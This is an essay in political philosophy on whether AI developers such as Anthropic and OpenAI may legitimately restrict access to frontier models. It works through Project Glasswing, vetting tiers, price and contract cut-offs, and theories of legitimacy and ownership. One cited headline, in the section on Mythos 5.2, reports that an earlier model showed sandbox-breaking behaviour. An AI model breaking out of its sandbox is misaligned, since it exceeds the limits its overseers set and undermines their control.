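# Whether private developers may legitimately exclude people from access to powerful AI systems

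## Legitimacy, justice and what it means to exclude

A handful of private companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models, and largely decide who may use them. They can keep a model to themselves, offer it only to chosen partners, require applicants to prove their identity, set a price most people cannot pay, or refuse access to whole countries. These are all forms of exclusion, meaning any deliberate act by a developer that keeps a person, firm or country from using a system or part of its abilities. Whether the companies have the right to do this is a fairly new question in political philosophy. Philosophers developed most of the relevant ideas, above all legitimacy and authority, by thinking about states, and it is not obvious that a company declining to sell something is much like a state.

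In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and withheld it from everyone else. Through this scheme, Project Glasswing, Anthropic aimed to let the makers of critical software fix flaws in their products. Hospitals have thin margins and run a lot of old software, and an attack on one can harm patients. Yet healthcare "appears absent from the partner list", Sha Edathumparampil, the chief digital officer of Baptist Health South Florida, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*.

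### Two complaints

The director of a hospital in that position can make two complaints. The first, about justice, is that Anthropic owes them access, because the hospital's patients are at risk, the model would help protect them, and a software company with a far bigger security team got access instead. Justice concerns who owes what to whom, and here mainly how people ought to share the benefits of AI. The second, about legitimacy, is that Anthropic has no right to decide, because nobody appointed it to rank the world's organisations by how badly they need protection. Legitimacy is the right to make and enforce a decision that others should respect even when they think it mistaken.

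Complaints about justice and complaints about legitimacy are easiest to tell apart by what would resolve them. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations and conceded, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that its first group had not represented healthcare well. Any hospital that got in no longer had a complaint about justice, but its complaint about legitimacy remained, because Anthropic still drew up the list and set the security requirements that each newcomer had to meet. If a health ministry acting under a statute allocated access instead and left the hospital out, the hospital's director might still think it deserved a place, but could hardly dispute the ministry's right to decide.

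Access has widened since then, but the company still decides who gets it. In November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.2 is broadly available, with filters that block high-risk security work and most biology research. Organisations apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2, which has looser filters, though Enterprise customers can also use it through a code-scanning product without applying. A hospital that can afford the Enterprise plan therefore has a weaker complaint of injustice than it had in April.

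### Refusing and binding

Authority is the power to impose duties on other people by making decisions. It differs from the ability to stop people, since a locked door can stop someone without putting them under an obligation. Much of the dispute over private developers is about whether they have authority over access or only a liberty to refuse it.

To have a liberty to refuse is to have no duty to agree. If a hospital asks a retired surgeon for free advice, she may decline without wronging anyone. Her refusal leaves the hospital's obligations unchanged, so its managers may ask another surgeon or work the problem out from her published papers. A power to bind lets its holder change other people's obligations. When a court orders the hospital to keep certain records closed, staff who were free to open them acquire a duty not to, and finding a way around the order becomes a wrong in itself.

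If Anthropic has only the liberty to refuse, the hospital has no claim to Mythos, but the refusal itself puts it under no obligation. The hospital may buy a rival's model or ask a Glasswing partner to look over its code. If Anthropic has the power to bind, the hospital has a duty to accept the refusal and not get around it, whether by borrowing a partner's login, using a leaked copy or training an imitation on the model's outputs.

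This matters for judging people who get round a refusal. Health-ISAC, through which the health sector shares warnings about security threats, mentioned claims that unauthorised people had already got into Mythos, according to TechTarget's *Health-ISAC*. If the claims were true, almost everyone would say that the intruders did wrong. Someone who grants Anthropic only the liberty to refuse access can agree, since breaking into other people's computers is wrong whether or not Anthropic has refused anyone. But that person cannot say that the intruders wronged Anthropic simply by disregarding its decision about who should have the model.

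Contracts also create duties, but only for the people who sign them. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Anthropic at first required nondisclosure agreements in Project Glasswing and later let participants share their security findings with outsiders. While those agreements were in force, a partner that had learned something useful to the hospital presumably had a duty to keep it quiet, because it had agreed to. The hospital had made no such agreement, so any duty it has to respect its own exclusion must come from another source.

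The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) sets out Arthur Applbaum's argument that legitimate authority does not always create a duty to obey. He draws on the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, in whose scheme the counterpart of a power is a liability. People under a legitimate authority are open to having their duties changed, but a given order may not in fact change them. On this view, Anthropic could have authority over access without every one of its refusals creating a duty to comply. Many philosophers still hold the older view that legitimate authority always comes with a duty to obey.

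Sometimes the liberty to choose is all that anyone needs. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), Jake Stone and Brent Mittelstadt give the example of a girl who chooses her birthday dinner and doesn't have to be fair to her brother in doing so. Silje Langvatn makes a related point about John Rawls in *Legitimate, but unjust; just, but illegitimate* (2016): there is little need to distinguish legitimate decisions from illegitimate ones where people cooperate voluntarily, can leave, and aren't coerced. A developer that turns away a customer with five other suppliers to choose from seems to be in much the same position as the girl. The comparison weakens as a customer, such as a hospital, comes to depend on one supplier.

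Stone and Mittelstadt also offer a way of framing the disagreement that both sides could accept. They assume that powers the law has already legitimated, such as an employer's power to hire and fire, need no further justification, but that new relations of power do. A relation is new if either the parties or the kind of power has changed. A developer will say that turning away a customer is one of the oldest powers in commerce. Its critic will say that nobody could previously choose which institutions learn of the holes in their software before attackers do. The framework does not settle which description is right, but it shows that the two sides disagree about whether the relation of power is new.

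### Legitimate but unjust, just but illegitimate

Rawls thinks people can have reason to respect a decision they consider unjust, because people in a free society go on disagreeing about justice and still need common rules. A rule that bound only those who thought it just could not serve as a common rule, so legitimacy must require less than justice. Langvatn reconstructs the details from Rawls's scattered remarks. A law is legitimate, on this reading, if an authorised body made it through recognised procedures and neither the procedure nor the result is too unjust. This limit leaves what Rawls calls "leeway" for a law to fall short of justice and still deserve respect.

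Whether Rawls allows the reverse case is less clear. On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a just political institution is always legitimate. Langvatn holds that a law can produce just results and still lack legitimacy because the wrong body made it, or made it in the wrong way. The two readings may be compatible, since one concerns whole institutions and the other single laws. Langvatn's reading is more useful for the hospital case because a developer's choice of customers is more like a single law than a whole institution.

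Other philosophers separate the two ideas more sharply. For Philip Pettit, a state is just if the order it imposes protects all its citizens from domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way, so a state can be either without being the other. John Simmons distinguishes between justifying states in general and legitimating one state in particular. Having states may be justified because everyone is better off with them, but in his view a particular state acquires the right to command its citizens only if they have actually consented to it. This distinction applies fairly well to AI, since someone may accept that somebody ought to control who gets a model like Mythos and still ask why it should be Anthropic.

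If legitimacy and justice can come apart, there are four possible combinations, and the hospital could meet any of them.

| | Just | Unjust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Legitimate** | A health ministry with a statutory mandate gives a defensive model to the hospitals most exposed to attack, and hears appeals. | The same ministry, under the same statute, gives the model only to hospitals in the capital. |
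| **Illegitimate** | A developer without any mandate claims the right to settle the matter, and picks exactly the hospitals that a fair ministry would have picked. | A developer cuts off a hospital because its director criticised the company, and orders its partners not to help. |

Real cases are harder to classify as legitimate or just. *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (The News International, 27 June 2026) reported that the American government had cleared a later model, Mythos 5, for some "trusted" American organisations, two weeks after ordering Anthropic to withdraw it on grounds of national security. If the order was lawful, an elected government used a power it had, which gives an American hospital a strong reason to accept the order as legitimate. A hospital in Nairobi that ran the same software and faced the same threats gained no access from the clearance.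 Anyone who thinks access should depend on need will call that result unjust, and may also doubt that the American government has any authority over a Kenyan hospital in this matter.

Anthropic's June expansion may belong in the lower left of the table. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A fair public body might well have used a similar test. But anyone who believes that a developer exercises only a liberty to refuse will object to this placement. On that view, Anthropic needed no mandate because it never claimed to bind anybody, and its choice was a sensible use of its own property.

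### What, how and who

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022), Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. He evaluates power by asking what its holders use it for, how they exercise it, and who has the right to exercise it. He uses "legitimacy" for the second question and "authority" for the third, though he notes that most political philosophers call the right to govern legitimacy. When the hospital's director says "you have no right to decide", the complaint is about authority in Lazar's sense.

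Anthropic has a reasonable answer about what to restrict. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) defends vetting because the same skill that lets a security team find and repair a flaw also lets an attacker exploit it.

Lazar's standards for how power is exercised are more demanding. The powerful should have no more power than their purpose requires. They should follow clear rules that people know in advance, apply them consistently, and give reasons for an adverse decision so that those affected can respond. Others must be able to hold them to these standards and ultimately replace them. The verification programme, which since October 2026 has had three tiers of access and an open application form, does better by these standards than a list of partners that Anthropic picked itself, because a hospital can at least find out about the programme and apply.

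It does not help answer the question of who has the right to exercise this power, since Anthropic designed the tiers and decides who qualifies for them. For Lazar, the right to exercise power over people comes from their authorisation, usually given through democratic procedures. When one party has power over many others, they are unequal, and the others do not govern their common life. Much of the equality returns if the party holds that power only because the others gave it. *Lecture I* (2024) illustrates the point with the Oversight Board that reviews Facebook's content decisions. Lazar finds the board's rulings often reasonable and its procedure impeccable, but denies that it has authority to govern, because Facebook created it unilaterally.

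Stone and Mittelstadt support the same separation with an everyday case. You may be a far better investor than your friend, devoted to your friend's interests and scrupulous in method, but none of this entitles you to run your friend's finances. The example is persuasive about the friend but less so about the hospital, because the money belongs to the friend, whereas the model belongs to Anthropic. To apply it to the hospital, a critic has to show that access to the model is partly a matter for the hospital or the public. Stone and Mittelstadt assume the equivalent in their example, since the finances are already the friend's.

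Other philosophers deny that the question of who holds power is separate from the other two. Richard Arneson thinks that using power well is enough to justify holding it, and Joseph Raz ties authority to whether following it helps people act on the reasons they already have. Lazar denies that competence confers the right to hold power, but he accepts that in emergencies, when enough is at stake, acting without authority can be right. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, where the regime had no right to rule but it was still better that it enforced the law against murder. In such cases the good at stake outweighs the objection that the ruler lacks authority, but does not answer it. Lazar adds that there is no need to override the objection if one could answer it without unreasonable sacrifice.

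That condition applies to Anthropic with more force now than it did in April. In June the company expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months. A firm that has to act quickly can plausibly say it had no time to find someone better entitled to choose. That defence is weaker for a standing programme with tiers and an application form, because the people running it have had months to look.

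### Being thought legitimate

A defender of the developers might try to answer the question of who may choose by saying that nearly everyone has gone along with them. The hospital executives whom Becker's Hospital Review interviewed wanted access or were making plans around the new models, and none disputed Anthropic's right to choose who gets it. Health-ISAC even warned that widening access too soon could lead to leaks.

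Acceptance of this kind is legitimacy in one sense of the word. The German sociologist Max Weber used the word for people's belief that those in power hold that power rightfully, whether the belief rests on tradition, faith in a leader, or trust in the legality of the arrangements. Social scientists need this descriptive sense because people who believe in an order obey it more steadily than people who merely find it convenient. The normative sense concerns whether the power is in fact rightful. Rawls, on Langvatn's account, thought Weber's definition insufficient because it gives no standard for when the belief is appropriate.

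People can be badly wrong about companies. Stone and Mittelstadt mention Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which seemed upstanding until their misconduct came out. They expect worse errors about automated systems, partly because the workings are often secret and partly because people stop questioning an institution once it is part of daily life. A hospital that uses Claude for its paperwork every day is not well placed to question whether Anthropic should choose which hospitals get Mythos.

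Gilad Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) deliberately uses the descriptive sense of legitimacy. Social media companies greatly widened people's access to information and to one another, but still faced a crisis of trust over who had put them in charge of public speech. Abiri argues that AI companies are heading the same way, and that written principles, appeals and review boards can improve how a company uses its power but cannot give it the authorisation it lacks. In the descriptive sense, though, a developer that the public wholly trusted would be legitimate even if nobody had authorised it. His argument is therefore a prediction about what the public will accept, and it needs a further premise, such as Lazar's, to show that a developer has no right to decide.

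## How AI developers have restricted access since 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could turn a short prompt into a passable news story, but released only a small version. The company said it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions over the following months, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and that November it released the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone could then download GPT-2 and keep it, so the restriction only delayed access by about nine months.

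In 2020 OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own computers and let approved customers send it requests over the internet. The leading American developers now offer their strongest models in much the same way. A developer that runs the model itself can screen customers, block particular requests, raise the price, or close an account after years of use, but it cannot do these things to someone who already has a copy.

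### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It explained why in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Largely without human steering, the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people with no interest in using them safely, and wanted to give defenders a head start.

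Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others, which it did not name and described only as organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure. Many more than 40 would fit that description, and the announcement did not explain how Anthropic had chosen among them. Most were not offered a way to apply, although maintainers of open-source software, whose code is public and often written by volunteers, could request access through a separate programme. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so Anthropic had made at least some of its choices before outsiders knew that access was available.

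The list has a sensible logic, because if Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw in its operating system, everyone who installs the update benefits, including hospitals that never use the model. This helps a hospital less with programs that a contractor wrote for it alone, or with old software that its maker no longer updates.

The list also gave some companies a commercial advantage. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and competitors outside the scheme could not use the model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new centre of power in a field where firms had long competed mainly on talent, data and infrastructure.

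Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the preview period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Participants could also access the model through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so three of the launch partners both used and distributed the model.

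By June, according to Anthropic, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The roughly 150 organisations it added that month came from more than 15 countries, and many maintain software that governments and other companies rely on. Anthropic said it had worked closely with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the American government before expanding. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

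This time Anthropic published a criterion, the catastrophic effect of a successful attack. It is a better guide than April's description, but an organisation could not use it to predict whether it would be admitted. The scheme also remained tiny. Its 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thought would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities.

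### Fable and Mythos

In the same June announcement, Anthropic wrote that it could not offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone without highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. A week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that it called robust enough. The two statements can be reconciled because Anthropic had said that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, and with Fable it largely gave up on precision. It said at the launch that it had tuned the safeguards cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

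In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for the Glasswing partners and planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of researchers.

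Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such substitution. Because this is an average, some users could be affected far more than others. A lawyer drafting contracts might never encounter a substitution, while a hospital's security team could encounter one every day. Biologists lost the most because Anthropic set the filter to catch most biology and chemistry requests for the time being, preferring an overly broad safeguard to a later release.

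A government order took both models offline within days, and Anthropic later restored them. In August it extended Mythos to more customers without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when people can prompt a model directly, because they can try to steer it towards an attack, and that someone who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has much less room for misuse. It therefore put Mythos 5 into Claude Security, its code-scanning product for Enterprise customers. Anthropic was also working with security firms to build the model into tools that hospitals and utilities already use, and it set up a $35 million fund of credits for securing open-source software.

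Later versions kept the division. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that Fable 5.1 was available to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. In early testing, the company counted about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks by the model's filters than with Fable 5.1 and about 40% fewer in biology, Help Net Security reported. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

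### How Anthropic vets applicants

Since 6 October 2026, people have usually gotten direct access to Mythos for security work by applying. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, each of which includes Mythos models and versions of the weaker Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Who may apply** | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
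| **Typical work** | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised mock attacks, writing exploits | Authorised mock attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
| **Approved users** | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers of access. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration number, describes its security work and attests that it has certain protections. For Red Team Access, a firm that tests other companies' defences can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers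 with professional certifications, and supply a client reference or an edited sample of its work.

A hospital would normally apply for Defense Access, which Anthropic says suits most operators of critical infrastructure, but some hospitals may not qualify. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login methods, and the hospitals without them probably have some of the most neglected systems.

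Anthropic moved members of Project Glasswing into the Specialized tier, so they did not have to apply from scratch. New applicants must show that they have authority to test systemically important infrastructure and list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running such infrastructure is not enough to qualify. Anthropic's private selection in the spring therefore still affects who has the most access.

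An applicant whom Anthropic refuses may apply again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. The programme's rules contain no provision for appeal to anyone else. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It reviews applications for the Specialized tier in collaboration with the American government. In April the company had suggested that an independent body, combining private and public organisations, might be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects of this kind, but it still runs the verification programme itself.

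### OpenAI's trusted-access programmes

OpenAI began vetting security professionals in February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. The programme started with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals can verify themselves, companies can request access for a team, and participants can reach higher tiers by doing more to prove they are defenders.

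SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI's programme grew from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members of the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had adapted for defensive work and that refuses fewer security tasks. OpenAI argued that access should depend on who is using the system, how they use it, and the evidence that they can be trusted. Project Glasswing stayed far smaller, partly because Mythos Preview had no public version, whereas GPT-5.4-Cyber was a variant of a model that OpenAI already offered.

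Companies applying to the programme fill in a form about their relationship with OpenAI, their professional purpose and how they plan to use the access. Under OpenAI's published participant terms, these answers become part of the company's contract, so a company that misdescribed its plans would presumably breach that contract as well as risk losing access.

OpenAI applies a stricter test in biology. On 16 April 2026, nine days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and related research, and offered it at first only to qualified Enterprise customers in the United States. It was working with Moderna, Amgen, Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, a research organisation, among others. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), an applicant must show that it is doing legitimate scientific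 research with a clear public benefit, has controls against misuse, and will restrict the model to approved users in secure systems.

OpenAI's staff decide who meets these conditions. According to the application page for the preview, *Request access*, a member of OpenAI's team would review each submission, and organisations it could not admit might be eligible later. Two of the conditions concern safety, but another requires a clear public benefit, so a trustworthy laboratory could still fail if the reviewers saw little public value in its work. Public funding bodies also judge research by its public value, but they usually rely on outside experts and answer to a government for the results.

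Since 11 September, eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply for access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an ordinary subscription does not include access, and an organisation needs an Enterprise or Business agreement before it can request it through the main programme.

It is harder to judge how much a rejected laboratory loses. GPT-Rosalind beat OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.4, on six of the eleven tasks in LABBench2, a benchmark of research work such as searching the literature and designing protocols. A laboratory without access could use a free add-on to connect OpenAI's general models to more than 50 biological databases and tools. In April, at least, OpenAI was withholding an advantage in some kinds of work, but the biologists it turned away could still do a good deal with its general models.

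### Price and commercial cut-offs

Price can exclude people without anyone assessing them. A hospital that wanted a model to read 100 million tokens of code and write 10 million tokens of findings would pay $3,750 at the price of Mythos Preview. It would pay $1,200 at the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which are $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Anthropic has also used price to ration scarce computing capacity. When it launched Fable 5, it included the model in paid subscriptions for two weeks. It said subscribers would then have to buy extra credits until it had enough capacity to restore the model to their plans.

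Developers have also cut off particular customers for business reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, the maker of a coding tool, less than a week's notice before withdrawing most of its access to Claude 3.x models. Reports had just appeared that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that those reports were the main reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, adding that computing capacity was also short.

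Windsurf, whose tool competed with Anthropic's Claude Code, replied that it had always been willing to pay and warned that Anthropic's conduct would harm others in the industry. Windsurf's customers had done nothing to provoke Anthropic's decision, but they could now use Claude models in Windsurf only with their own accounts. The takeover that had prompted the decision fell through the following month.

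Two months after the Windsurf decision, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. Anthropic had found that OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code to test GPT-5 before its release, and called this a direct violation of its terms of service. Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI described its access as a normal way to compare models and improve safety.

OpenAI made a similar decision about Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX bought in 2026. On 28 August it gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the final day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* attributes this to distrust of the new owner. OpenAI said that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI, also part of SpaceX,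 had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Cursor's contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI did so but gave the longest notice the contract provided for, and acknowledged that the decision would most affect the developers who used its models through Cursor.

The cut-off never took effect. OpenAI extended Cursor's access beyond the November deadline and on 2 December announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed the tool Grok Build. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, the agreement includes stronger protections over how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs, and also covers the newer GPT-6 models. SpaceX, one of the largest companies in AI, had bargaining power that most of the programmers who relied on Cursor lacked. Those programmers spent three months unsure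 whether they would have to change tools.

The six methods differ most in how much a person can do after being refused access, but none includes an appeal to someone independent of the developer.

| Method | Example | Who decides | Reason given | Appeal or other remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **No release** | GPT-2's full version until November 2019; Mythos Preview for the general public | The developer | Misuse, such as fake news or cyberattacks | None announced |
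| **Chosen partners** | Project Glasswing, April to October 2026 | Anthropic, after discussions with the American government | Protecting software on which many people depend | None announced; Anthropic later opened applications |
| **Vetting** | Cyber Verification Program; Trusted Access for Cyber; GPT-Rosalind | The developer; for Anthropic's highest tier, in collaboration with the American government | The same abilities help defenders and attackers, or researchers and makers of weapons | Anthropic allows a new application after seven days; OpenAI told laboratories they might be eligible later |
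| **Capability filters** | Fable's blocks on cybersecurity and biology | Anthropic sets the rules and classifiers apply them | Misuse, and copying by rival developers | A weaker model answers; organisations and some individuals can apply for looser filters |
| **Price** | Extra credits for Fable 5 | The developer | Limited computing capacity | None, though prices have fallen |
| **Termination** | Windsurf, OpenAI and Cursor | The developer, within its contracts | Competition, or past breaches of terms | Negotiation, as with SpaceX, or whatever the contract allows |

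## The view that an owner may refuse any customer

On one view, an AI developer may refuse a customer without a mandate from the public, just as a boatbuilder may turn down an order. Anthropic raised money, hired engineers, paid for computing power and built Claude, so Claude belongs to Anthropic. A hospital that is refused access to Mythos still has everything it had before it applied, so Anthropic needs no special authority to turn it away.

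### How Nozick thinks people come to own things

The best-known defence of ownership in this strong sense is the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Under his entitlement theory, whether someone justly holds a thing depends only on how they got it, not on how much other people need it or how wealth is distributed overall. A person may justly acquire something that nobody owned, receive it through a just transfer from someone entitled to it, or receive it as redress for an earlier injustice.

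Nozick's most famous argument for this, as reconstructed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, starts from whatever distribution of money the reader thinks fair. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. He ends up $250,000 richer and the original distribution no longer holds, but everyone who paid was entitled to the money and chose to spend it. Nozick asks how the result could be unjust. Rawls answered that people earn their money knowing that the system will tax some of it, so taxing Chamberlain breaks no promise to him. That answer allows for taxing a rich developer, but it doesn't obviously allow for telling the developer whom to serve.

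A developer's ownership of its model seems to come from a chain of voluntary transfers. Investors chose to hand over their money, and the company paid chipmakers, power companies and engineers, then made something new from what it bought. Selling access is another transfer that needs both sides to agree, and if Anthropic doesn't agree, the model stays Anthropic's. Other people already have a duty to leave alone what someone else owns, so a hospital that used a leaked copy of Mythos would wrong Anthropic as a thief wrongs any owner, however poor Anthropic's reasons for refusing the hospital access.

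Nozick's theory is weakest on acquisition, which is how people come to own unowned things. The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke thought they did so by mixing their labour with the thing. Nozick asks whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has just wasted the juice. He never offers a full alternative, which the Stanford entry calls a serious problem because the whole theory depends on acquisition being able to create a title. Developers paid for their chips, but they collected most of their training text without paying anyone, and Nozick leaves it unclear what that entitles them to.

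### Freedom to choose one's dealings

A developer can defend its refusals by appealing to freedom of contract, without mentioning property. A consultant may decline work even though she owns nothing her clients want except her time. *What is Freedom of Association, and What is its Denial?* (2008) defines freedom of association to include the liberty to refuse or end a relationship, unless a person has voluntarily taken on an obligation to continue it. This definition fits the commercial cut-offs fairly well. When OpenAI moved to stop supplying Cursor, it was limited by the contract it had signed.

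The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill held that adults may unite for any purpose that doesn't harm others, and may choose the company they like best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* counts businesses as associations, alongside chess clubs and churches. It also places associations on a continuum from the intimate to the impersonal, and the reasons for leaving people free to choose their friends are much weaker at the impersonal end. OpenAI's distrust of a company it accused of breaking promises somewhat resembles a person's refusal to work with a cheat, but Anthropic's decision on a hospital's application form is very little like either.

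Kimberley Brownlee (2015), in *Freedom of Association*, argues that even individuals may refuse to associate only as long as nobody needs their contribution. Her argument concerns fundamental social needs, and nobody needs a language model the way a child needs company. Still, a similar condition seems reasonable in commerce. One supplier's refusal is usually harmless because others will take the order, so the number of other suppliers matters.

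### Worse off than what?

Nozick accepts one limit on ownership, which he adapts from Locke and calls the Lockean proviso. Locke said that a person who takes something from the common stock must leave "enough, and as good" for others. In Nozick's weaker version, nobody gains a permanent right to a previously unowned thing if losing the freedom to use it makes other people worse off. Someone who would break this rule may still take the thing if they compensate those people.

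The proviso still applies after a thing is sold or circumstances change. The owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, even if the others dried up after he acquired his. But a medical researcher who invents a drug from easily available chemicals may refuse to sell it except on his own terms. His taking the chemicals leaves the sick no worse off, since they could get the same ones.

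All this depends on what "worse off" is measured against, and Nozick admits that he hasn't settled the baseline. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, test hospitals' software for flaws, and each makes $10 million a year. A developer lets Birch use a new model and refuses Alder. Birch now finds in an afternoon what takes Alder a month, and customers switch. If both firms had the model, both would do well, because hospitals would buy more testing at lower prices. The yearly profits might look like this:

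| | Alder | Birch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Nobody has the model** | $10 million | $10 million |
| **Only Birch has it** | $6 million | $15 million |
| **Both have it** | $12 million | $12 million |

Alder is $4 million worse off than it would be if the model did not exist. Nozick would reject Alder's apparent complaint, because he says explicitly that the proviso does not cover the harm people do to a seller by making the same goods and competing with him. Alder lost its customers to a better-equipped rival, but it did not lose the free use of anything, since the model would not exist without the developer.

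Compared with a world in which both firms have the model, Alder is $6 million worse off. The refusal accounts for the whole gap, because Alder competes with Birch in both cases. If this is the right baseline, the refusal harms Alder in just the way the proviso is meant to prevent, and the developer owes it compensation. But this baseline assumes that Alder would have had the model if the developer had not claimed it. That assumption holds for a natural water hole, which would exist without its owner, but not for a model, which exists only because the developer made it. Nozick says in a footnote that the case changes if the last water hole survives only because its owner took precautions to save it, and a developer is more like that owner.

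So Alder needs an argument that the model, or something that went into it, was already open to everyone. Alternatively, it could reject Nozick's exception for competition. *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* sets out a stricter proviso, which compares people's position with the nearest world in which the appropriator did not exist. It also forbids an owner to waive her claims in a way that leaves others worse off. Licensing the model to Birch alone is a waiver of that kind, so if the rule applied to models, Alder would have a complaint even when measured against the first baseline. But the same work concludes that nobody has ever validly appropriated any natural resources, which Alder would presumably not want to accept because it would undermine its ownership of its own office.

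The comparison with the medical researcher is also weaker than it looks, because his rivals can buy the same chemicals, whereas only a few companies can assemble the chips needed to train a frontier model. In *Locke, Meet Claude*, Kevin Frazier (2026) generally wants Locke's ideas to protect AI from government interference, but he allows that a few firms' control of scarce computing power may become a problem on Locke's own terms, since Locke thought people could keep only what they could use before it spoiled. A developer could reply that it bought its chips at the market price and that manufacturers keep making more. That seems a fair answer to Alder, which never wanted to train a model, but it would be less satisfying to a university laboratory that did.

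Nozick would let independent inventors use and sell their inventions despite other people's patents, and he would limit patents to roughly the time independent discovery would have taken. If rivals match Mythos as soon as Anthropic predicted, any right to stop them from building such a model would last a year at most under Nozick's rule of thumb. But refusing to sell one's own model doesn't stop anyone from building another, so the right to refuse needs no time limit.

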